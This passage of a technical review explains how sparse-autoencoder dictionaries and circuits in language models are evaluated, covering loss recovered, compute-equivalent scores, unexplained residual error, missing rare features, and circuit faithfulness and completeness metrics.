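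The divergence is clearest with dictionaries trained directly on the model's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compares these end-to-end dictionaries with standard ones on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. An end-to-end dictionary learns to minimize the KL divergence between the spliced model's predictions and the original model's, rather than to copy the activation. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The language model's weights stay fixed, and a sparsity penalty applies as before.

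All the dictionaries started with 46,080 features and worked on the residual stream just before layer 6. Braun and colleagues selected a standard and an end-to-end dictionary that raised the loss by almost the same amount, 0.145 and 0.144 nats, from an original loss of 3.139. The standard dictionary used 69.4 active features per token and the end-to-end dictionary used 27.5. With the same baseline, their loss-recovered scores would be almost equal. But the end-to-end dictionary was much worse at reproducing the model's activations at that layer and every later one.

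One explanation is that some of the standard dictionary's features represent variation that the model doesn't use. Another is that the end-to-end dictionary gets good predictions through a different computation from the original model's, for instance by exploiting a later transformation that the original model uses for something else. To make the second possibility less likely, Braun and colleagues trained a third type of dictionary, with an added penalty for changing the activations at later layers. The selected example used 36.8 active features and raised the loss by 0.125 nats. Its errors in the later layers were close to those of the standard dictionary. This suggests that much of the reduction in features does not depend on a different computation.

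Training on the output also took 2 to 3.5 times as long, and the features from the purely end-to-end version were not robust across random seeds, the arbitrary starting points of training. Braun and colleagues also consider Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. They argue that performance is a reasonable target because an explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible. Even so, a high loss-recovered score is weaker evidence for a dictionary that was trained to achieve it. In that case, similar activations in the later layers are a more independent check.

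The loss can also miss changes in a model's predictions, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If the spliced model moves probability from one wrong token to another, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence from the original model rises. Ognev and colleagues therefore report both loss recovered and KL divergence, which averaged 96.3% and 0.274 nats for their separate dictionaries.

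### How much less training would do the same damage

Gao and colleagues consider the fraction of loss recovered hard to interpret, because even a very poor explanation can score highly against a zeroed residual stream. They prefer to express the damage in terms of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. The measurement has three steps:

1. Splice in the reconstruction and measure the loss.
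2. Use ordinary models of the same family, trained with different amounts of compute, to find how loss depends on compute.
3. Find the amount of compute at which an ordinary model reaches the spliced loss, and divide it by the compute that went into the original model.

OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. The activations came from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute (pretraining is the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text). OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes the same result as "roughly 10x less compute". Measured against zero ablation, the dictionary's loss recovered was 98.2%.

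Both figures can be correct because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 nats, a model with a tenth of the compute has 2.2, and zero ablation gives 13.0. A dictionary with a spliced loss of 2.2 then corresponds to 10% of the compute and recovers 1 − 0.2 ÷ 11 ≈ 98.2% of the loss. If another tenfold cut in compute adds another 0.2 nats, a dictionary with a spliced loss of 2.4 would correspond to only 1% of the compute but still recover 96.4% of the loss.

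The compute measure doesn't need an ablation baseline, and it distinguishes between good dictionaries that all score in the high nineties on loss recovered with a zero-ablation baseline. A figure of 10% of the compute means that the dictionary's errors reduce predictive performance as much as a tenfold cut in training compute would. It doesn't mean that the dictionary explains 10% of GPT-4's computation, or that the other 90% is missing from the list of features. The spliced GPT-4 may also fail on different texts from a model trained with less compute, even if their average losses are the same.

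The method is harder to use outside large laboratories because it requires a series of comparable models trained with known amounts of compute. The GPT-4 result comes from 64-token passages, so it hardly measures how well the dictionary preserves information from much earlier in a long document.

### Reported scores from 2023 to 2026

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. A dictionary of 4,096 features for those neurons recovered 79% of the loss relative to zero ablation, meaning that splicing it in raised the loss 21% as much as zeroing the MLP did. A dictionary of 131,072 features, 32 times as many, recovered 94.5%.

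Bricken and colleagues warn that such percentages may mislead, because they expect a long tail of features that each account for very little of the loss. For example, one of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. If a dictionary raised the loss by 3 nats on every Arabic token and changed nothing else, the average loss would rise by 0.0013 × 3 ≈ 0.004 nats. Given the 10-nat gap in the earlier example, this severe failure on an entire script would lower the score by only 0.04 percentage points. They also caution that not all of the features have a clean interpretation, and suggest a stricter test that replaces the activations with those predicted from the written labels.

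In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features were "dead" (not active on any of 10 million sample tokens), leaving about 12 million in use. Only 7% were dead in the GPT-4 dictionary, and Gao and colleagues attribute the lower share to changes in the starting weights and the training objective.

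More recent work mostly uses smaller models with public weights. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained standard dictionaries of 65,536 features on four layers of Pythia-1.4B. These explained between 82.3% and 90.2% of the variance as the number of active features varied from 40 to 320. Ognev and colleagues' separate dictionaries, with 128 active features, explained 83.1% of the variance on average.

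| Work | Model and place | Dictionary | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer transformer, MLP neurons | 4,096 features | 79% of loss recovered, against zeros |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer transformer, MLP neurons | 131,072 features | 94.5% of loss recovered, against zeros |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle of the residual stream | 1 to 34 million features, fewer than 300 active | At least 65% of variance explained |
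| Braun and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 small, residual stream before layer 6 | 46,080 features, 69 active | Loss 0.145 nats higher |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, residual stream five-sixths of the way through | 16 million features | 98.2% of loss recovered, against zeros; 10% of pretraining compute |
| Poduval and colleagues, 2026 | Pythia-1.4B, residual stream at four layers | 65,536 features, 40 to 320 active | 82–90% of variance explained |
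| Ognev and colleagues, 2026 | Four models of about 1 billion parameters, residual stream | 128 active features | 83.1% of variance explained; 96.3% of loss recovered, against the average |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The 96.3% from 2026 and GPT-4's 98.2% use different baselines. With the gaps in the earlier example, 96.3% against the average would be about 98.5% against zeros. The 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet measures variance, while the 79% for the first dictionary for the one-layer model measures loss, so the lower figure doesn't show that Sonnet's dictionaries were worse. The models also differ greatly in size, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features. OpenAI estimated in 2024 that a full map of the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features.

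Scores also vary within a single model, so a score from one favorable layer is a poor guide to the rest. For Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features at every layer. Reconstructions of the residual stream preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next few, and then gradually improved toward the end. Reconstructions of the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, reduced performance more than those of the residual stream or the MLP. For attention outputs, the larger dictionary was also less stable than the smaller one at the same L0. He and colleagues suggest that it may have divided useful features into less consistent fragments.

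### Replacing several layers at once

A fuller explanation of a model would have to work at many layers together. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, using published dictionaries with 131,072 features, 50 of them active at a time. With dictionaries spliced in at layers 10, 20 and 30, the loss was 3.55 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.9% for the right token. With seven dictionaries, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, the loss was 7.83 nats, or a typical probability of about 0.04%.

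Chen and colleagues then trained small adjustments to the model's weights, leaving the dictionaries fixed, to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's. The loss fell to 2.45 nats with three dictionaries and to 2.78 with seven. This makes it more practical to study features at several layers. But because the adjusted weights belong to a different model, the lower loss shows only that the dictionaries can support similar behavior after adaptation, not that they capture more of what the original Llama model computes.

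How the damage accumulates depends on what each dictionary receives, and Poduval and colleagues distinguish two tests on this basis. In the first, every dictionary receives the clean activation from an untouched run of the model. With standard dictionaries for the residual stream, the last reconstruction then overwrites all earlier changes, so this test is a poor measure of how errors build up. In the second, sequential test, each dictionary receives what the model computes after the earlier replacements, including the effects of their errors.

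To compare joint with separate damage, Poduval and colleagues subtract the sum of the single-layer rises in loss from the rise when all the layers are replaced:

interaction = Δ(all layers) − Σ Δ(each layer alone)

If two replacements raise the loss by 0.5 and 0.7 nats separately and by 0.9 nats together, their interaction is 0.9 − (0.5 + 0.7) = −0.3 nats. The interaction was strongly negative for the standard dictionaries on Pythia-1.4B, especially with few active features, so adding the single-layer increases in loss overstated the joint increase. This may be because dictionaries at different layers lose some of the same information, which the sum counts more than once. Adding or averaging single-layer scores therefore does not give a reliable score for the whole model.

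Poduval and colleagues tried to reduce this overlap. They predicted each selected layer's activation from the previous selected layer with a linear formula, and trained the later dictionary only on what the prediction missed. The new dictionaries' full reconstructions explained less of the variance than those of standard dictionaries, 78.0% to 86.4%, but with clean inputs they gave the model a lower loss at every level of sparsity. With 320 active features, the loss was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model. In the sequential test, standard dictionaries did better with very few active features, and the new ones did better with 160 or 320.

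Because errors across layers are so damaging, researchers who trace features through a model have often added the residual back at each layer, as Chen and colleagues note. Attribution graphs, which replace the MLP in each layer with transcoders, do the same with error nodes. This preserves the model's output, but some of the influence on that output passes through unlabeled numbers.

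## What the unexplained part contains

Even a good dictionary leaves a residual. If the residual is noise, researchers can ignore it. If it consists of features that the dictionary lacks, a larger dictionary should reduce it. If it comes from structure that no short sum of features can represent, researchers need another method. Researchers have good evidence of missing features and some evidence of structure that short sums represent badly, but nobody knows how much of the residual is noise.

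### Predicting the residual from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the residual directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They took published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations. They then looked for the grid of weights B that best predicts the residual from the activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. Good predictions suggest that the dictionary consistently misses certain directions. For example, suppose an activation has three independent numbers (a, b, c) and the dictionary rebuilds only the first two. The residual is (0, 0, c), and a linear formula that keeps only the third number predicts it perfectly. If the dictionary instead rounded each number to the nearest whole number, and the numbers varied widely, a linear formula would predict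 almost none of the residual.

The formula captured 15% to 72% of the variation in the residual, depending on the dictionary, which Engels and colleagues summarize as about half. A similar formula for the residual's squared length captured 70% to 95%, and they put the typical figure above 90%. The activation therefore predicts the size of the dictionary's error on a token well, and its direction less well. Shi and colleagues caution that the "half" figure weights all entries of the residual equally, however much each varies, so it isn't exactly half of the residual's variance.

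The formula's predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, so the formula does more than scale up the reconstructions, which are about 10% too small in these dictionaries. If it only scaled them up, its predictions would point in the same direction as the activation, and the similarity would be 1.

Larger dictionaries also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, though their errors were lower. Engels and colleagues could predict a larger dictionary's squared error on each token well by multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on that token by a single constant.

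### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the residual, Bx, the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. They then used the effect of dictionary size to estimate how much of the linear error comes from features that a larger dictionary would find. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token, the fitted curve is

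unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it represents absent features. The first is a floor of 18.6% that the curve approaches but never goes below. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across dictionary sizes, at a level below this floor. The gap between the two is linear error that would remain however large the dictionary became.

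At 16,384 features, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal. Together with the curve, this gives a rough breakdown for two sizes.

| Share of the activations' variance | 16,384 features | About 1 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12% | 3% |
| Linear error that remains | 3% | 3% |
| Nonlinear error | 16% | 16% |
| Total unexplained | 31% | 22% |

On these figures, a dictionary 64 times as large captures most of the absent features but removes less than a third of the residual. But the floor is an extrapolation, and nobody has shown that better methods can't go below it. At several other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were fewer dictionaries to compare at those layers.

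Noise could produce such a floor. OpenAI's researchers had also needed a constant term to fit their dictionaries' errors, and suspected that activations have a component without sparse structure. To check this, they trained dictionaries on random data with the same number of dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, the error then fell as n^(−0.04), compared with n^(−0.26) for activations from GPT-2 small. At those rates, a dictionary ten times larger would cut the error by about 9% on random data and about 45% on the real activations. Larger dictionaries would therefore do little to reduce the error from unstructured noise, but this doesn't show that the floor in real models consists of noise.

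Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each of their two kinds of error, linear and nonlinear, to test whether the two differ. The dictionary for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These modest differences are consistent with the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features.

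The model uses some of the nonlinear error, the part that is hardest to capture with dictionaries. Splicing in the reconstruction together with either the linear or the nonlinear error recovered loss roughly in proportion to that error's size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear error.

Engels and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. Gradient pursuit, a slower and more careful method of choosing the active features, lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the model predicted 4% to 14% of that error. Some of what seems unexplained at one layer may therefore come from earlier computation that other dictionaries already describe.

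### Is the residual worse than random error?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their dictionary reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions far more. If dictionary errors were random, both replacements should have changed the predictions by similar amounts, so the result suggested that dictionaries systematically lose information that affects the model's predictions.

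Later work traced much of the difference to the choice of random errors. Gurnee's errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If a model used only 50 of 1,000 directions, such an error would have on average 5% of its squared length in those 50. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced these errors with differences between two activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same pattern of variation. They repeated the comparison on about 2 million tokens. Gurnee's result held up, but the new errors generally did about as much damage as the dictionary's. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

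The residual is therefore not unusually harmful for its size. But an error in a realistic direction is still damaging, because it resembles a change in what the activation represents. End-to-end dictionaries are an exception, since their large residuals do little damage. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations increasing distances along the error directions of these dictionaries. The predictions hardly changed until a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations was about 82.

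A small part of an activation can also have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and others divided the model's representation of a concept into two parts, one of which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. When they replaced that part with the corresponding part of a second concept's representation, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder had this effect in 5% of trials. The experiment did not test which part a sparse autoencoder would miss, but it shows why a residual of 7% could have either a small or a large effect on the output.

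Dictionaries may also omit information about how features combine. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds artificial activations by adding up dictionary features. Real activations are surrounded by plateaus, regions in which small changes barely affect the model's output. The artificial activations lacked these plateaus, even when the researchers matched some statistical and geometric properties of the features in real activations. A list of features and their typical strengths was therefore not enough to reproduce how the model responds to real activations.

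### Features too rare to find

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah proposed a different kind of gap. A dictionary of 13 million Claude features included some for San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasoned that each neighborhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. If each had a feature, the model would contain at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion.

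Olah suggested that these rare features may be the "dark matter" of neural networks. They might make up the vast majority of features, although each matters little on average because it is seldom active. Researchers might never find those below a certain frequency without much more efficient methods. Engels and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the whole residual.

The argument is informal, and its weakest step is assuming that each known place has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can specify a concept by combining broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. So the reconstruction may still represent a coffee shop that has no feature of its own.

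Templeton and colleagues also tested coverage directly in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt that named it and took the five most active features on the last token. A model wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label specifically indicated the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

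They then compared coverage with how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. They used between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common names almost always had a feature and very rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was slightly below

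1 ÷ (number of features in use)

The smallest dictionary had about 1 million features in use, so the threshold was roughly one appearance per million tokens. In the largest, with about 12 million in use, it was one per 12 million. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of features in use, the three dictionaries' results fell on nearly the same curve. By extrapolation, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use. If a sparse autoencoder also needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data required grows in the same proportion.

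The frequencies are approximate, since a text search for "lead" also finds the verb. It is also unclear whether the frequency that matters is the one in the dictionary's training data or the model's, because the two were so similar. Still, the relation makes Olah's argument more concrete. A test on a few million tokens would probably never include a concept that appears once in a billion, so a dictionary could lack that concept without lowering its loss recovered or variance explained. The same is true of a feature for a goal that the model rarely acts on.

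Rare features alone would not obviously produce a floor in the residual. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a simple model in which each feature is either present or absent, and larger dictionaries add features in order of frequency. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−1.5), the missing part shrinks as n^(−0.5), where n is the dictionary size. Each tenfold increase in dictionary size then reduces the missing part to about a third of its previous size, so it approaches zero.

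### Features that curve

One possible cause is that some features are not single directions. Language models represent weekdays and months as points around a circle in two dimensions. A dictionary could rebuild every point on a circle from a few directions, but this may require two active features at a time. The sparsity penalty can instead favor many features that each cover a short arc.

Suppose only one feature can be active at a time, with whatever strength fits best. Four evenly spaced features leave about 18% of the squared length of points on the circle unexplained, eight leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%. The additional features improve the score without adding a new concept. Michaud and colleagues observed a similar gradual improvement in sparse autoencoders that they trained on a circle, and the gains continued into dozens of features before stopping.

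A dictionary can miss rare features if it uses most of its capacity to divide one curved feature into finer and finer pieces. In a numerical simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature curved and all the others simple. When the error on the curved feature fell slowly enough, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million of the features in the data, because nearly all of its capacity went to the curve. They do not know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they let the points vary in distance from the center as well as in angle, which may be more realistic, the sparse autoencoders stopped dividing the curve early.

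Curvature might also explain why some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analyzed 844 published dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy locally at each layer and how strongly the occupied region curves. These measurements predicted how much a layer would benefit from a larger dictionary, including at layers left out of the fit. Formulas based only on a layer's depth did worse.

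Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary the two separately. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. The error that remained at the largest size, 4,096 features, depended mainly on curvature and was almost zero for flat surfaces. In Gemma, only six layers had enough dictionaries to estimate an error floor, and within each model the floor was higher where curvature and dimension were higher. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the floor would persist in an unlimited dictionary.

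### Computation in attention

Even a dictionary with no residual would describe only the activations, not how the model computed them. This gap is largest for attention. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a dictionary may show a feature for "Mary" on the second word and another on the last word, just before the model predicts "Mary". It doesn't show why attention copied that name rather than "John".

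Splicing in reconstructions doesn't test whether the concepts explain the attention pattern, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, because the model's later attention layers still compute that pattern from whatever input they receive. Shi and colleagues note that attribution graphs also leave the pattern unexplained, since they take it as fixed for the prompt.

Some researchers therefore decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Bushnaq and others that divided about 28 million weights of a four-layer language model into 38,912 simple components. Some components span several attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. Between 6,500 and 7,000 components were in use, and this number barely changed when the researchers allowed more or fewer components, whereas transcoders in the same comparison used more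 features whenever they were given more. The stable count is encouraging, but the decomposition was incomplete. A deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output.

### Larger and more specialized dictionaries

Training dictionaries on a single domain shrinks the residual in the way the split into linear and nonlinear error would predict. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B trained only on clinical text with general-purpose ones. On clinical text, the specialized dictionaries left a smaller residual, and a linear formula could predict less of it. Apparently, they had used their capacity for medical features that the general dictionaries lacked, so most of the remaining error was nonlinear. However, a dictionary trained only on clinical text does not show what the model does on other text.

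Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment that gives more direct evidence of missing features. Leask and others took features from a larger dictionary that pointed in directions unlike any in a smaller one. Adding these features to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared reconstruction error by about 10%.

However, a missing concept does not always leave a trace in the residual. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that the best possible dictionary can leave a feature out only if that feature varies enough while the dictionary's own features are inactive. A feature for "labrador" fails this condition if the dictionary has one for "dog", because labradors appear only where dogs do. The best dictionary then has to mix the labrador direction into its "dog" feature, even if the two directions were originally at right angles. This makes the residual smaller without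 giving any feature the label "labrador".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which considers, among other questions, whether this mixing is permanent. They assume that every activation is exactly the sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list. They then prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list still approximately recovers the most common atoms, if the number of active features is suitable and the training data are sufficiently varied. Their proof guarantees only a limited number of atoms. For example, if the frequency of the i-th atom is proportional to i^(−2), a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many, although many more were recoverable in simulations.

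The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers:

- **Features should persist as dictionaries grow.** Of the features in dictionaries of 4,096, 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other had a close match in every larger dictionary.
- **Dictionaries trained on different data should share features.** Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of training sets. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15% and usually near zero.
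- **Large dictionaries should have both broad and narrow features.** For spelling, geography and biological species, average recovery at every level of detail was highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features.

In some cases a broad feature disappeared at intermediate dictionary sizes and later returned. The feature for the prefix "a" became less accurate as narrower ones such as "ab" and "ap" replaced it, then recovered in the largest dictionaries. This drop in accuracy disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest ones. Some concepts may therefore seem to be missing because the limit on active features is too strict rather than because the dictionary is too small.

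These results make it more plausible that larger dictionaries approach a stable list of features instead of dividing the same activations in arbitrary new ways. But matching features does not measure the residual, and a feature that persists across sizes could still be a piece of a curve. The assumption of an exact sum also excludes activations with a dense or unstructured component. If this assumption held for Gemma, the apparent floor would have to come from limited dictionary size, imperfect training or a poor choice of sparsity.

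## The share of a behavior that passes through named features

Loss recovered and variance explained are averages over large samples of text, so they don't show how a model arrives at a particular answer. To explain a single behavior, researchers trace which parts of the model produce it, name those parts, and measure how much of the behavior passes through them.

### Circuits

A *circuit* is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for one behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually predicts "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect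 that "John" appears twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a group called the name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

The researchers measured performance with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, a gap that makes "Mary" about e^3.56 ≈ 35 times as probable as "John". To test the circuit, they replaced the output of the attention heads outside it with its average over similar sentences with three different names. This average keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name repeats.

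Let F(M) be the average logit difference for the full model M, and F(C) the difference when only the circuit C works normally. A good circuit should then meet three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the full model.
- Completeness: for every set K of components in the circuit, |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small, so the circuit and the model suffer equally from the same damage.
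- Minimality: for every component in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing the component after K changes the result noticeably.

The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so it kept 87% of the performance. That 87% can't be attributed to the circuit's 26 heads alone, because the MLPs ran normally throughout the test, and the model cannot do the task when researchers disable all the MLPs after the first layer.

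A circuit can be perfectly faithful but incomplete. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR gate, so that its logit difference is 4 when either works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who finds only C₁ measures F(C₁) = F(M) = 4, which is perfect faithfulness. Let K be all of C₁. Removing K from the proposed circuit leaves nothing, so the logit difference is 0, but removing K from the model leaves C₂, so the logit difference is still 4. The gap of 4 between these results shows that the proposed circuit is incomplete.

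The same example explains the wording of the minimality criterion. In the full explanation, which contains both circuits, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing because C₂ compensates. Its removal has an effect only after the researcher has removed C₂.

GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to their circuit. A smaller circuit that left out the backups and the heads that work against the correct answer came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, but simple tests more easily showed that it was incomplete.

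Completeness is much harder to check, because 26 components have 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets. The 26-head circuit and the full model gave similar results when randomly chosen subsets, or whole groups of heads such as the name movers, were removed from both. But a search that built up a subset one component at a time, to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore faithful but far from complete in the worst case. Every component passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

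Knowing the circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure. Because the heads detect repeated names, the researchers added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. The 87% does not apply to the altered sentences because the researchers had not analyzed how the circuit behaves on them.

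Later work often uses a cheaper completeness test. Researchers remove the circuit from the model and check whether the behavior disappears. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this score as

completeness = (result without the circuit − result with everything removed) ÷ (result of the full model − result with everything removed)

The best value for this completeness score is 0, whereas for other completeness scores it is 1. In the OR example, C₁ alone has a faithfulness of 1, and its completeness is also 1 because the model still works perfectly without C₁. This test detects the missing backup, but it uses only one set K, the entire circuit.

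### How the test changes the score

The figure of 87% depends on how the researchers disabled the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven earlier circuit studies and finds that no two used the same procedure. When Miller and colleagues tested the GPT-2 circuit again, several changes moved its score:

- Disabling individual connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially.
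- Replacing activations with those from another sentence, called resample ablation, generally gave a lower score than replacing them with averages.
- Disabling the other components at every token position, instead of allowing each head to work at the positions named in the circuit, lowered it.
- Sentences that began "John and Mary" scored higher than those that began "Mary and John", when John was the repeated name in both.

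One combination, which disables connections and distinguishes between token positions, best matches what Wang and colleagues proposed about the model. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit's output typically favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

The score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 0.5) ≈ 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores in the GPT-2 test. Scores for individual sentences varied widely there, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the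 worst case as well.

No ablation procedure is correct for every purpose, because the choice of replacement activations partly determines what the circuit has to explain. One example is a tiny transformer with a known algorithm, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces the connection's activation with one from another input, which changes nothing, so a circuit can leave the connection out. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, which destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include the connection. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the general rule that a part with a constant, nonzero output can make a circuit look very bad under zero ablation and very good under resample ablation.

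The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which researchers used for a shared task in 2025, standardizes the datasets and the metrics. It also avoids choosing a single circuit size. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's connections, its two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 for circuits up to half the model's size and 1.3 for larger ones. CPR is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.9, which looks good because the high values offset the low ones. CMD is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, which shows that the circuits rarely behave like the model.

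According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR may be suited to finding the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD to explaining the model's full algorithm, including undesirable behavior. But CMD can give a worse score to a method that correctly finds components with a negative effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that such a method will put these components in the circuit early, which lowers faithfulness at small circuit sizes and increases the distance.

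Stricter tests and newer data give little reason to assume that published circuits are close substitutes for the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a circuit does better than the full model on at least half of the inputs, as expected if the two were equally good. None of the circuits from naturally trained models passed, and all but the indirect-object circuit did much worse than the model.

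*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) returns to the indirect-object task in GPT-2, using automatically found circuits that each contain 5% of the connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A small change in the wording of a task can thus make a weak explanation worse than the baseline, though other automatic methods or larger circuits may do better.

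### From circuits to attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs are large components, and each takes part in many unrelated behaviors. A finer explanation would use features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduces a way to explain a model's behavior on a single prompt with an *attribution graph*, whose nodes include the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs.

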